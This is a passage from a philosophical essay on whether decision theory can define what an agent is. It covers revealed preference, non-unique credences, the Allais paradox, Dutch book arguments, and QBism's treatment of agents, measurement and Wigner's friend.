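Revealed preference theorists try to avoid this by starting from choices. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, objects that choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows what the chooser believes. Suppose the walker picks up a long black bag in the hall, and it turns out to contain a tripod. If she thought it contained her umbrella, her choice suggests that she wants to stay dry, but if she knew about the tripod, it suggests that she wants to take photographs. An observer sees her take the same bag in both cases but can't see which act, in Savage's sense of a function from states to consequences,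 she thinks she is choosing.

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts part of this objection. She argues that it commits the revealed preference theorist only to a "limited mentalism" about options. The modeller has to consult the agent's mental states to say what the agent is choosing between, but can still treat the agent's preferences among those options as essentially behavioural. This seems reasonable for an economist studying shoppers, who undoubtedly have beliefs. It is much less useful for defining an agent, because the definition would then apply only to things that already have mental states. Schwarz's account of options led to the same difficulty.

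Another objection is that preferences cannot explain choices if they are only patterns of choice. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, rejects the view of explanation behind this objection. On a unificationist view, we explain things by bringing many of them under one pattern, so a preference can explain a choice without being a separate cause of it. This reply resembles Bennett's unity condition for beliefs and wants. Beck (2024), in *The specter of revealed preference theory*, examines three strategies for rehabilitating revealed preference and rejects all three.

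We also observe choices one at a time. A walker might take an umbrella rather than a raincoat on Monday, a raincoat rather than a hat on Tuesday, and a hat rather than an umbrella on Wednesday. Either her preferences violate transitivity or she has changed her mind. To call this a violation, we have to assume that the three choices express one set of preferences belonging to one agent. So we cannot infer ≽ from observed behaviour until we have decided where an agent begins and ends in time, as well as what its options are.

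### Two walkers with the same preferences

Savage's uniqueness result depends on his assumption that a consequence is equally valuable in every state. Karni (2007), in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs*, points out that the axioms don't imply this assumption and that no choice among Savage's acts can test it.

Suppose one walker has a credence of 0.5 in rain and the utilities from the original umbrella table, while a second has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The second walker's utilities in rain are the first's multiplied by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and her utilities in dry weather are the first's multiplied by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5.

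| | Rain | Dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First walker's credences | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Leave the umbrella | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Take the umbrella | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Second walker's credences | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Leave the umbrella | 0 | 25 | 5 |
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 20 | 8 |

The first walker thinks rain and dry weather equally likely. The second thinks rain four times as likely as dry weather, but differences in comfort matter four times as much to her when it is dry. Every act has the same expected utility for both women, because in each state the factor by which their credences differ cancels the factor by which their utilities differ. They would therefore make the same choices among any bets on the weather. Since they have the same preferences, both satisfy all of Savage's axioms if either does. P3 doesn't distinguish them, because it requires only that consequences keep their order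 from state to state, not that the gaps between them stay the same size.

In general, we can assign each state s any positive number γ(s), as long as the numbers stay within fixed bounds. If we multiply each credence p(s) by γ(s), rescale the results to add up to 1, and divide the utilities in state s by γ(s), the ranking of acts does not change. Infinitely many credence functions therefore fit the same preferences.

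New evidence would not expose the difference. Suppose both walkers see a barometer rise, which they know happens on 20 per cent of rainy days and 80 per cent of dry ones. By Bayes' theorem, the first walker's credence in rain falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the second's from 0.8 to 0.5. Each act now has an expected utility of 8 for the first walker and 12.5 for the second, so both are indifferent about the umbrella. Karni proves that new evidence never exposes such a difference, so even someone who watched Savage's agent learn could not recover her credences from her preferences.

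These cases are realistic. In Bradley's example, utilities vary with the state because income is worth more or less to someone who is ill. If the second walker is the real one, a theorist who follows Savage will attribute the wrong credences to her. Karni argues that such mistakes can have economic costs. In his example, an employer knows an agent's preferences but attributes the wrong credences to her, and so fails to design a contract that gives her the intended incentives.

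Karni's own solution lets the agent influence what happens. In his framework she chooses an action together with a bet, as when someone diets and exercises to reduce the risk of a heart attack and also buys health insurance. If she updates by Bayes' theorem and the possible observations are varied enough, her credences are unique after all. The proof works because evidence now affects how she compares actions, and anyone who attributes the wrong credences to her will wrongly predict some of those comparisons. But to apply the theorem, one must already distinguish the agent's actions from the effects she believes they influence, which is more information about agency than Savage needed.

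A defender of the short definition could drop the uniqueness requirement and count as an agent anything for which at least one suitable pair of credences and utilities exists. Both walkers would then be agents, but there would be no fact about which of them thought rain more likely than not, unless something besides preference settled it. Most people would take the walkers' own answers, or one walker's surprise at finding the pavement dry, as good evidence of what they believed, which suggests that there is more to belief than its contribution to preference.

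### Credences that are not probabilities

The philosopher Lyle Zynda found a different kind of non-uniqueness, which does not involve utilities that vary with the state. The theorem guarantees only one suitable *probability* function, but a theorist can drop the requirement that beliefs be probabilities and change the rule for choosing to match. For example, we can replace each credence p with b = 9p + 1, so that beliefs run from 1 to 10. The walker with a credence of 0.3 in rain now has a degree of belief of 3.7 in rain and 7.3 in dry weather. These add up to 11, so they are not probabilities. If she weights each utility by (b − 1)/9 instead of b, her preferences are the same as before. We can therefore describe her either as maximising expected utility with probabilistic beliefs or as following another rule with beliefs that break the laws of probability.

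Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, use the function 1/(1 − p) − 2, where p is a credence. It is negative when p is below 0.5, and they set it to infinity when p is 1. The function violates all the axioms of probability but ranks propositions in the same order of likelihood as p does.

One reply is that these functions describe the same beliefs in different units, as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperature. Zynda accepts a strong version of this reply, on which the only real facts about a person's beliefs are those that all the representations share. On this view, it can be a fact that the walker thinks dry weather more likely than rain, but it can't be a fact that she thinks it much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg think this leaves out too much, because the size of the gap between two credences presumably helps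 to explain how long people take to choose between bets. People need longer to decide between bets on two similarly improbable claims than between a bet on 2 + 2 = 4 and a bet on an absurdity.

Zynda's result seems less damaging to the short definition than Karni's. All the functions Zynda considers represent the walker as thinking the same event more likely, whereas Karni's two walkers disagree about which of two events is more likely.

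### Outcomes described too finely

Whether a pattern of choice violates the axioms depends on how we describe the outcomes. John Broome gives the example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, staying at home to visiting Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences go round in a circle, so no utilities fit them. But Maurice can explain himself. Mountaineering frightens him and sightseeing bores him, so he would rather stay at home than go to Rome. Staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering, however, would be cowardly. On his account there are two ways of staying at home, and the circle disappears:

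| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Home, having turned down Rome | 3 |
| Rome | 2 |
| Mountaineering | 1 |
| Home, having turned down mountaineering | 0 |

This trick works on any circle. If each outcome's description includes the alternatives that were available, no outcome occurs in two different choices, so the choices cannot conflict. Any system can then be treated like Dennett's lectern, with a utility of 1 for whatever it does and 0 for everything else. Unrestricted redescription therefore makes P1 compatible with any behaviour. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) use a somewhat different framework to prove that every system has at least a trivial interpretation in terms of goals and beliefs.

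Broome's answer is to let us distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice is consistent if cowardice is a good reason to prefer one way of staying at home to the other. If it isn't, rationality requires him to be indifferent between them, and his preferences are irrational. This is a plausible standard for criticising Maurice, because we can ask him for his reasons and judge them. It is hard to apply to a thermostat or a bacterium, because to decide whether it could rationally distinguish two outcomes, we would already have to know whether it can have reasons at all and what counts as one.

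Finer descriptions also separate preferences further from choices. Maurice can never choose between his two ways of staying at home, because each belongs to a different pair of alternatives. Savage's framework would still require him to rank them. It would also include an act that delivered "home, having turned down mountaineering" when nobody had offered him mountaineering. Redescription is therefore a poor way for revealed preference theorists to rescue the axioms, because they want preferences to show up in choices.

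If we keep the descriptions coarse instead, many people violate the axioms. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, a person draws one of 100 numbered tickets. The amounts below come from a later version by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2,500 | 2,400 |
| B | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| C | 0 | 2,500 | 0 |
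| D | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |

Many people choose B over A, because B is certain, and C over D, because the chances of winning are almost the same and C pays more. Only the last column changes between the two problems, and within each problem it is the same for both options, so this pattern violates the sure-thing principle. If u(0) = 0, choosing B implies that 0.34 · u(2,400) is greater than 0.33 · u(2,500), and choosing C implies the opposite.

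Redescribing the outcomes can make these people's choices satisfy the axioms too. Drawing ticket 1 after choosing A might count as "nothing, having given up a certain 2,400", which is worse than plain nothing. So the short definition excludes many people if outcomes are described coarsely, and nothing if they are described finely enough. What counts as an agent therefore depends largely on the right level of detail, which the axioms do not specify.

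### Descriptions of choice or states of mind

These problems look different depending on what we take credences and utilities to be. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) define behaviourism as the view that the mental states in social-scientific theories are only constructs that redescribe behaviour. They defend mentalism, the view that those states are real phenomena, like electrons. They stress that mentalism need not reduce the mind to the brain, and they reject the more radical proposal to replace beliefs and preferences with brain processes.

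Their main opponents are the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who in 2008 argued for a "mindless economics". They held that choices are the only evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory. On this view, Karni's two walkers would be two ways of writing down one pattern of choice, and it would make no sense to ask which credence in rain was correct.

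Dietrich and List object that sciences regularly find new kinds of evidence. Physicists treated the Higgs boson as purely theoretical before they could detect it, and economists could likewise come to use verbal reports or physiological measurements. Even if choices were the only evidence, they argue, the theory could still be about something other than choices, just as archaeologists study old pots to learn how people lived.

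These arguments show that economists can reasonably believe in unobserved mental states, but not that those states have the structure Savage described. The case for the Higgs boson rested on experiments that could have failed to find it, and mentalists about credence need comparable evidence.

Meacham and Weisberg doubt that a representation theorem can establish what a person's credences and utilities are. They compare a person whose preferences satisfy the axioms to a cash machine, which can be represented as a tireless human bank teller although it isn't one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Because the theorem takes only preferences as input, it still yields Holmes's old credences and utilities, which he no longer has. A behaviourist would say that the story is impossible,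 but that relies on a claim about how belief relates to preference that the theorem doesn't prove. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, also notes that the theorems don't show that the probabilities constructed from preferences are a person's degrees of belief. He instead starts from probabilities and utilities and uses them to justify norms for preference.

Behaviourists define agency more broadly than mentalists do. For them, a company, an animal or a machine can be an agent as long as its choices fit the axioms, whatever produces them. But it must make choices, and behaviourists have no agreed way to separate choices from other movements. Thoma's view admits fewer agents, because it holds that a system's mental states help determine its options. For mentalists, fitting the axioms is at most evidence of credences and desires. A system may fit the axioms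 perfectly without having credences, or violate them and still have both credences and desires.

### People who violate the axioms

Taken strictly, the short definition implies that a person who chooses B and C in Allais's problem is not an agent, which is hard to believe if she can explain her choices. Such people are not rare. Meacham and Weisberg cite repeated findings of Allais-type choices, and of preference reversals that suggest violations of transitivity. They also note that many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. We could explain this by saying that people get extra satisfaction from a proportionally larger discount, but if every habit and bias counts as part of utility, then utility is just whatever is left of preference after we subtract belief, and it is trivial that people maximise it.

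A more lenient definition would count anything that approximately satisfies the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg reply that the claim is empty if "approximately" is too loose, and that otherwise other theories approximate human choice better. One is cumulative prospect theory, on which people evaluate gains and losses separately and do not weight outcomes simply by their probabilities. Some economists still defend expected utility as a description of behaviour, though Meacham and Weisberg think the evidence is against them. But the definition doesn't require expected utility to be the best approximation, and a rough fit might be enough if the aim is only to distinguish people from rocks. A defender of the definition would still have to say how rough the fit may be, and compare it with the fit of explanations that don't mention agents.

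Another suggestion is that a person's credences are those the theorem would assign if her preferences satisfied the axioms. But her preferences could change in many ways to satisfy them, and different changes would give different credences. The person who chose B and C could become consistent by switching to A or to D. Her actual preferences do not determine which change is relevant, and she already has beliefs without making either change.

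Meacham and Weisberg's most telling objection is that decision theorists advise people to maximise expected utility, which makes sense only if people can fail to do so. If someone had to satisfy the axioms to be an agent, every agent would already be following the advice, and it would not apply to anyone else. One could reinterpret the advice as "become an agent", but Meacham and Weisberg point out that no one could use this to choose between options, since every option maximises expected utility for some credences and utilities.

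Anyone who uses the axioms to criticise choices therefore needs another account of what an agent is. The person who chose B and C must count as an agent for some reason other than consistency, such as her ability to consider the sure-thing principle and decide whether to change her mind.

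## The personalist reply, from de Finetti to QBism

Personalists agree that decision theory does not define "agent", but they deny that it should. On their view, a probability is one person's degree of belief, and decision theory is advice on how that person can keep her beliefs and choices consistent. The person who chose B and C in Allais's problem can use this advice without a definition of "agent", just as the reader of a logic textbook doesn't need a definition of "reasoner".

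### Consistency among one person's opinions

In 1926, Ramsey measured the strength of a belief by how far its holder would act on it. He saw ordinary life as a series of bets, in which someone who walks to the station is betting that a train will run. He took the laws of probability to be rules of consistency for such beliefs, and held that a clever opponent could take money from anyone who broke them, whatever happened. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently reached much the same view, and defined a person's probability for an event by the price at which she would bet on it. Savage started from preferences instead of prices. He allowed that his axioms could be read as predictions about behaviour, but was mainly interested in them as a standard of consistency resembling logic.

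Fuchs and Stacey (2016), in *QBism*, recall that de Finetti printed "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST" in the preface to his main book. He meant that a probability is not a physical property. Fuchs and Stacey defend him against people who define probability by frequency. They argue that this definition is circular. An event with a probability of 0.75 need not occur exactly 750 times in 1,000 trials. It is only likely to occur about 750 times, and "likely" is another probability. A personalist avoids this circle by starting from somebody's opinion.

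Personalism puts few limits on what that opinion can be. Suppose the walker's credence is 0.3 in rain, 0.1 in snow, and 0.5 in one or the other, and that rain and snow can't happen together. These credences conflict, since the first two add up to 0.4, but probability theory doesn't determine which of them she should change. She has to go back to her own experience and decide. The agent therefore supplies all the numbers in the theory, and only she can correct them.

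Fuchs and Stacey think it would be absurd to expect the theory to produce the agent as well. They write that a logician and the logic he uses belong to different categories, and that a probability textbook doesn't contain what you would need to reconstruct its reader. In *FAQBism*, DeBrota and Stacey (2018) answer the question "Don't you have to define 'agent'?" with a plain no, for the same reason that nobody has to define the agent in a standard decision problem.

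This is a good defence of the theory as advice, but it is less helpful for working out which things the advice is for. A parrot that says "it's raining" and then "it's not raining" has contradicted itself only if it was asserting something, and logic can't settle whether it was. Logicians can ignore parrots because they have other ways of telling who makes assertions. Personalists likewise rely on some other way of telling who has credences.

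### A sure loss needs a loser

The personalist's main argument for the laws of probability uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if it rains, another pays $1 if it snows, and a third pays $1 if it does either. The walker will buy or sell each ticket at a price equal to her credence, which is $0.30 for rain, $0.10 for snow and $0.50 for either. A bookmaker buys the first two tickets from her and sells her the third. The table gives her gain or loss on each.

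| | Rain | Snow | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells "rain" for 0.30 | −0.70 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Sells "snow" for 0.10 | +0.10 | −0.90 | +0.10 |
| Buys "rain or snow" for 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Total | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

If she had priced the third ticket at $0.35, the bookmaker would have reversed the trades, and she would have lost $0.05 in every case. Only a price of $0.40 protects her, and that price follows the rule that the probability of one or another of several mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. Similar bets would guarantee her a loss if she set a price below zero or above $1.

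The argument applies only to someone who trades. If three dials on a weather station show 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5, the readings are as inconsistent as the walker's prices, but the dials don't trade, so they can't lose money. A vending machine could buy and sell tickets at these prices, but its owner would bear the loss.

The argument also assumes that the person always prefers gaining money to losing it, as DeBrota and Love (2021) state in *Quantum and Classical Bayesian Agents*. If the walker wanted to give the bookmaker ten cents, her prices would serve that purpose.

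The argument also assumes, less obviously, that one bettor makes all three trades. Suppose instead that three strangers make one trade each. The stranger who sells "rain" gains $0.30 if it stays dry, the one who sells "snow" gains $0.10 if no snow falls, and the one who buys the third ticket gains $0.50 if it rains or snows. Together they are certain to lose $0.10, but no one of them is certain to lose. If the three are a couple and their child who share their money, the same trades are a Dutch book against the household. So we must know who counts as one agent before we can say whether anyone has been inconsistent.

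The same issue arises over time. Pienaar (2020), in *Extending the Agent in QBism*, points out that someone who fails to revise her credences by Bayes' theorem is not automatically open to a Dutch book. Arguments that she faces a sure loss require her to follow some other rule that the bookmaker knows in advance, and to bet both before and after the evidence arrives. They therefore assume that the earlier and later bettors are the same agent. Pienaar holds that updating belongs to a different kind of coherence, which a person adopts because of regularities in her experience.

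These assumptions don't weaken the argument as advice. The statistician Dennis Lindley, whom Fuchs and Stacey quote, described personalism as a tale of "one person contemplating the world and not wishing to be stupid". Such a person already knows that she bets, that she minds losing, and whose money is whose. But an observer who doesn't know these things about a system can't learn them from the argument.

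### Quantum states as credences

QBism extends personalism to physics. Christopher Fuchs, Rüdiger Schack and others developed it from an earlier view called Quantum Bayesianism. QBism has forced personalists to say more about agents than de Finetti did.

Physicists describe a system such as an electron by a quantum state, a mathematical object from which they calculate the probability of each result of each measurement, using the Born rule. DeBrota and Stacey show that the state of an electron's spin, one of the simplest quantum systems, is equivalent to three probabilities, those of finding the spin "up" rather than "down" along the vertical and along two perpendicular horizontal directions. A physicist who is certain she will find the spin "up" vertically, but has no idea what she would find in either horizontal direction, assigns 1, 0.5 and 0.5. If probabilities are personal credences,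 then the quantum state is too, and two physicists can assign different states to the same electron without either being wrong.

In textbook quantum mechanics, a quantum state changes smoothly while nobody measures the system and jumps when someone does. Physicists disagree about what counts as a measurement, and so about when the jump happens. For QBists, the jump is a person revising her beliefs after an experience. They define a measurement as any action she takes on the world outside her, if its consequences matter to her, and the outcome as her experience of those consequences. In *Respecting One's Fellow*, DeBrota, Fuchs and Schack (2020) count opening a box of cookies and crossing a street as measurements.

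Their treatment of the double-slit experiment shows what the quantum part adds. A source fires a particle at a screen with two slits, and a second screen records where it lands. Suppose the experimenter has a credence of 0.5 in each slit, and a credence of 0.2 that the particle will land in a certain strip given that she has seen it pass through either one. If she intends to watch the slits, probability theory requires a credence of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2 in the strip. If she doesn't intend to watch, she is planning a different experiment, and probability theory alone doesn't connect the two experiments. The Born rule does, and depending on the set-up it can give a credence anywhere from 0 to 0.4. QBists therefore regard it as an extra consistency rule added to decision theory. They also hold that if nobody checks the slits, there is no fact about what a check would have found.

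### Agents and users

In *QBism, Where Next?*, Fuchs (2023) deliberately defines an agent broadly, as something that can "freely take actions" on whatever is "external to itself", and adds that the consequences must matter to it. Fuchs defines a user of quantum mechanics more narrowly, as an agent that applies the quantum formalism normatively, as a guide to better decisions.

| System | Agent? | User of quantum mechanics? |
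|---|---|---|
| Werner Heisenberg in 1924 | Yes | Not until he helped to invent it in 1925–26 |
| Dogs and euglena (single-celled organisms) | Not ruled out | No |
| Artificial life | Not ruled out, if it is possible | Open |
| Computer hard-wired to follow a look-up table | No | No |
| Electron | No | No |
| Research team | May count as one agent | May count as one user |

It took QBists some time to draw this distinction clearly. Khrennikov (2015), in *External observer reflections on QBism*, says that in 2001 he asked Fuchs whether Ivan, a hunter in the taiga who has never heard of quantum mechanics, would make proper predictions about simple quantum experiments. He repeated the question at later conferences but didn't get an answer that satisfied him until 2015. The answer was that the theory's users are people who know the Born rule, so Ivan isn't one. Ivan would still be an agent under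 the later definition.

Fuchs and Stacey report another exchange that helps explain what a user is. A correspondent objected that ants already use probabilities, since researchers can model their paths with suitable probabilities and utilities. The QBist replied that to use probability theory, one must use it internally and as a norm. An ant whose path fits the model isn't trying to make its credences consistent. Meacham and Weisberg drew the same distinction between satisfying a representation theorem and having the credences in it.

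QBists have not always sounded so liberal about what counts as an agent. Zwirn (2019), in *Is QBism a Possible Solution to the Conceptual Problems of Quantum Mechanics?*, reports that QBists told him privately that a computer programmed to use quantum mechanics would not be an agent, and that humans are the only agents known today. Marchildon (2014), in *Why I am not a QBist*, thought QBism would be consistent and well defined once its supporters defined the agent precisely, and offered "a mentally sane *Homo sapiens*" as an example of such a definition. That definition would settle which things are agents, but it would not explain what makes sane humans agents.

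### "Freely" and "external to itself"

"Freely" could mean that nothing determines what the system does, which would exclude the hard-wired computer. But it wouldn't exclude electrons, since Fuchs grants that an electron may act autonomously, and even a look-up table would meet the condition if it were connected to a radioactive source that selects between rows.

This reading is also awkward for decision theory. DeBrota and Love say that an agent's freedom must never be compromised, and that a system that loses it is no longer an agent. They then build simulated "rational agents" that always maximise expected utility. Given the original umbrella table, such an agent takes the umbrella, because taking it has an expected utility of 8 and leaving it has 7. Its credences and utilities determine its choice unless options tie for the highest expected utility. DeBrota and Love say they aren't aiming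 for a realistic model of agency, so they don't contradict themselves. But if freedom requires that nothing determine the choice, the ideal agent of decision theory is free only when there is such a tie.

Perhaps a system acts freely when its own beliefs and desires determine what it does and no one controls it from outside. That fits the ideal agent and Fuchs's remark that the excluded computer is wired "from the outside". It is also close to Schwarz's account of what an agent can do, and both presuppose beliefs and desires. It is also unclear how much outside wiring disqualifies a system, since nobody programmed the euglena, but natural selection shaped how it responds to light.

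The phrase "take actions" raises the same problem that choice did earlier. A euglena swims towards moderate light. If we call this an action and not just a movement, we are already treating the euglena as an agent.

The phrase "external to itself" implies that the agent has a boundary. DeBrota and colleagues require a strict separation between the agent and what it measures, and exclude cases where an agent acts on itself. But someone can take her own temperature. If that counts as a measurement, her body must be outside the agent. Yet QBists treat instruments as extensions of the person using them, so on their view the thermometer is part of the agent. Pienaar asks whether a scientist who learns to use a new instrument has become a different agent. DeBrota and Stacey answer that it doesn't matter where the agent ends as long as one is consistent within each scenario. That is sensible advice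 for a physicist setting up a problem, but she still has to decide where the boundary lies.

### "Matters to it"

The clause about consequences rules out most of the things that don't count as agents. Fuchs thinks an electron fails it because it is hard to believe that anything matters to an electron. Most people would agree, but this relies on a judgement we already make, and it doesn't help with euglena, about which people disagree.

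Savage's axiom P5, which rules out indifference between all acts, is not enough to define mattering in decision-theoretic terms, because an observer can describe even Dennett's lectern as satisfying it. The clause about mattering therefore has to mean that the system really has preferences, which is what the definition was supposed to help us find out.

Consequences may instead matter to whatever can feel them. QBists make experience central, and Zwirn asks whether agents must therefore be conscious. He reports that QBists are reluctant to accept this and hold that experience is enough, while admitting that experience and consciousness are hard to separate. If mattering is a kind of feeling, then agency under this definition is at least as hard to recognise as feeling. If it is something simpler, such as contributing to survival, then euglena easily qualify as agents, but a computer virus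 might too.

Fuchs explains the phrase "matter to it" by saying that an agent can be "analyzed fruitfully in teleological terms", that is, in terms of purposes. He then mentions Dennett's works as an example of definitions of agency that he doesn't recognise from his own point of view. Yet his explanation is close to Dennett's definition of an intentional system, since in both cases an observer finds it useful to describe the system in a certain way.

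Unlike Dennett, Fuchs requires autonomy, and he asks only for purposes, not for beliefs. He might also mean that a fruitful analysis is evidence that things matter to the system, which would put him further from Dennett, but then he hasn't said what mattering is. If mattering consists in the fruitful analysis, the clause no longer excludes a good chess program running from a look-up table, because "it moved the king to protect it" is a useful description of what the program does, and only the word "freely" would exclude it.

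The explanation also seems to conflict with the reply about ants. In that reply, the QBist dismissed a model that fits the ant's behaviour from outside because it leaves out whether the ant itself struggles to be consistent. Fuchs can answer that the question there was whether the ant is a user, and that being an agent requires less. That is consistent, but it means that QBism identifies users from the inside and agents from the outside.

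### Is a look-up table a Turing machine?

DeBrota and colleagues ruled out as an agent a computer program that deterministically "chooses" its actions from a look-up table. Three years later, Fuchs repeated this exclusion and made it much wider by adding in brackets that such a computer is "essentially a Turing machine".

A look-up table lists an output for every input it will ever receive. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a finite table of instructions, each of which depends only on the machine's current internal state and the symbol in front of it. It can write, read and erase symbols on an unlimited tape. A look-up table for adding two ten-digit numbers needs about 10²⁰ entries, one for each pair, and can't add eleven-digit numbers. A Turing machine can add numbers of any length with a short list of instructions. If a table must respond to everything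 it has received over 100 steps, with ten possible inputs at each step, it needs 10¹⁰⁰ entries for the last step alone. A Turing machine can instead keep a record on its tape and revise it, and it can carry out Bayesian updating and calculate expected utilities to any desired accuracy.

What the two have in common is determinism. If someone fixes the instructions and the inputs, the output is fixed in both cases. For any deterministic machine that runs for a limited time with a limited set of inputs, there is also some table that gives the same outputs. Fuchs may have meant no more than this. But then it is determinism that disqualifies the computer, and tables have nothing to do with it. (Whether a system's inner workings matter when its outputs match those of a table is a question about functionalism.)

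If every Turing machine is excluded, so is any ordinary computer program. This is hard to reconcile with Fuchs's statement that IBM may or may not be able to build a user of quantum mechanics out of silicon and copper. He could say that such a machine would need a source of real randomness. But a radioactive source would provide that, and adding one seems too small a change to turn a machine into an agent.

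### A team as one agent

Fuchs suggests that scientists who share notebooks, calculations and observations could count as a single agent and user. He asks why Napoleon's Grande Armée shouldn't be one agent for some purposes. He also quotes Pienaar on a volleyball team whose members all know at once who will take the ball, though none of them could say where the idea came from.

The Dutch book argument gives this some support. A team with one budget can suffer a sure loss that no member suffers alone, so it has a reason to make its members' credences agree. A shared budget might therefore be enough to bring about that agreement, even though shared notebooks are not.

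QBism also says that the outcome of a measurement is an experience of the agent, and it is much less clear that a team can have an experience. The physicist David Mermin, another supporter of QBism, wrote in a passage quoted by Khrennikov that he and another person "are not jointly a user", because neither has access to the other's experience. Zwirn raises the same objection to DeBrota and Stacey, who wrote that the agent may be a community when someone gambles on consequences beyond her own lifetime. Zwirn says he understands what it means for one human to have an experience, but not what it would mean for a community to have one. Fuchs concedes that the idea of a collective agent may contradict other parts of QBism. A team seems to satisfy the decision-theoretic part of QBism better than the part about experience.

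### Does everything become an agent?

Fields (2018), in *Autonomy all the way down*, argues that Fuchs's earlier statements make every physical system an agent. Fuchs had said that people choose their measurements autonomously. John Conway and Simon Kochen proved that if the past doesn't determine experimenters' choices of measurement, it doesn't determine the particles' responses either, which would make particles autonomous too. Fuchs had also agreed with the physicist John Bell that it is silly to reserve measurement for humans or living things, and had suggested that the relation between observer and system holds between any two parts of the world. Every interaction would then be a measurement. For a QBist, a measurement is an action whose consequence is an experience that changes the agent's beliefs, so Fields concludes that electrons must have experiences and beliefs.

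He draws some odd consequences. When a physicist reads the beam current of the Large Hadron Collider from a computer, the collider is equally measuring the physicist. Electrons obey the Born rule perfectly while people are bad with probabilities, so electrons would be better than people at following the rule as advice. The universe minus any two systems would also be an agent. It would observe everything that passed between those two systems, and its up-to-date credences would effectively be objective probabilities, which QBists reject.

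The 2020 definition blocks the last step of the argument by requiring that an agent be autonomous and that the consequences matter to it. Since a measurement is by definition an agent's action, two electrons that collide aren't measuring each other. DeBrota and Stacey describe measurement as the kind of interaction that physics understands best, which leaves room for other kinds. The reply about ants also answers the claim that electrons are experts at following a norm, because something that can't try to follow a norm isn't good at following it, however well its behaviour fits.

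This seems an adequate answer to Fields, but it rests almost entirely on "matters to it". Without a way to tell whether consequences matter to a system, nobody can say how far up from the electron agents begin. Fields also quotes Fuchs as saying that agency "is not a derivable concept", so the criterion won't come from the physics.

### Outcomes that exist only for agents

Zwirn objects to the comparison with logic and probability. In ordinary probability theory, he says, the user plays no part in the events. Whether it rains doesn't depend on anyone's credence, so nobody needs to define the person who holds that credence. QBists, however, say that a measuring device can't produce a result without an agent. Since this makes the agent part of the theory, Zwirn thinks QBists must say what an agent is.

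Zwirn slightly overstates the contrast. In Savage's theory, states don't depend on the agent, but consequences do. In the umbrella table, rain is a state and can occur with nobody there, but a miserable wet walk is a consequence and requires a walker. QBists keep the consequences. They accept that there is an external world, but they don't describe it as a set of states, each with a definite result that a measurement would merely reveal. This difference still supports Zwirn's conclusion, because an observer can no longer first describe what happened and then ask whether an agent was there.

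A QBist can reply that each person uses the theory for herself. When I calculate, the outcomes are my own experiences, and I don't need a criterion to know that I am having them. Other people are parts of the world about which I have credences. *FAQBism* gives an example in which Alice meets a system that she designates as "Bob", asks him about his experiences, and may or may not take account of what he says. *QBism, Polishing Some Points* (2025) extends this to the question of who is an agent. If a user believes that a system will pass a Turing test (converse like a person), or that she would miss its company, these beliefs belong in the quantum state she assigns to it, along with everything else she expects of it.

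This answers Zwirn as far as calculation goes. But a belief that Bob is an agent must have some content, and the user's expectations about conversation are only about her own experiences. QBists also make general claims about the world, for instance that every agent's measurements bring something new into it. We need to know what the agents are to know what that claim covers. *What is Physics For?* (2026) notes that even "objectivity" in QBism means what stays the same across a community of agents, and that physicists usually leave this community implicit.

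### Wigner's friend

The physicist Eugene Wigner devised a thought experiment in which it matters who counts as an agent. His friend, alone in a sealed laboratory, measures a particle that she thinks is equally likely to turn out "up" or "down". She sees "up". Wigner, who is outside, treats the whole laboratory, including her, as a quantum system. The state he assigns to it changes smoothly and never jumps to a result.

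He is less certain than she is because he hasn't heard the result, but his quantum state doesn't describe ordinary ignorance. Fuchs and Stacey point out that with sufficiently advanced equipment, he could reverse the whole process and return his friend and the particle to their initial states. Given his quantum state, he is certain that this would succeed. If he thought instead that the laboratory was already in either an "up" state or a "down" state, with equal probability, the same calculation would give the reversal only a 50 per cent chance. So he seems committed to denying that there was a result, even though she has just seen one.

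QBists say that the friend's state is about what she will experience if she measures the particle again, while Wigner's is about what he will experience if he opens the door or operates his equipment. Wigner's state doesn't describe the friend's experience, so it can't contradict it. DeBrota and colleagues insist that the friend may likewise treat Wigner, and even the walls of her own laboratory, as a system outside her, so neither of them has a privileged view. In a more recent version of the puzzle, the friend seems to make bad predictions if she adopts Wigner's state, which includes her. DeBrota and Love reply that requiring her to adopt it would deprive her of her agency.

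Other things could take the friend's place in the laboratory. If it contains only a detector, on the QBist view there is no outcome until an agent interacts with it. If it contains a person, there is already an outcome for her. A dog that presses a lever to set off the measurement and gets food if the result is "up" is presumably an agent, though not a user of quantum mechanics, so there would be an outcome for the dog but no second quantum state to compare with Wigner's. It is hard to say whether there would be an outcome for a euglena that swims towards a lamp. In every case Wigner can assign the laboratory a state that changes smoothly, so his calculation doesn't show whether there has been an outcome for an agent inside.

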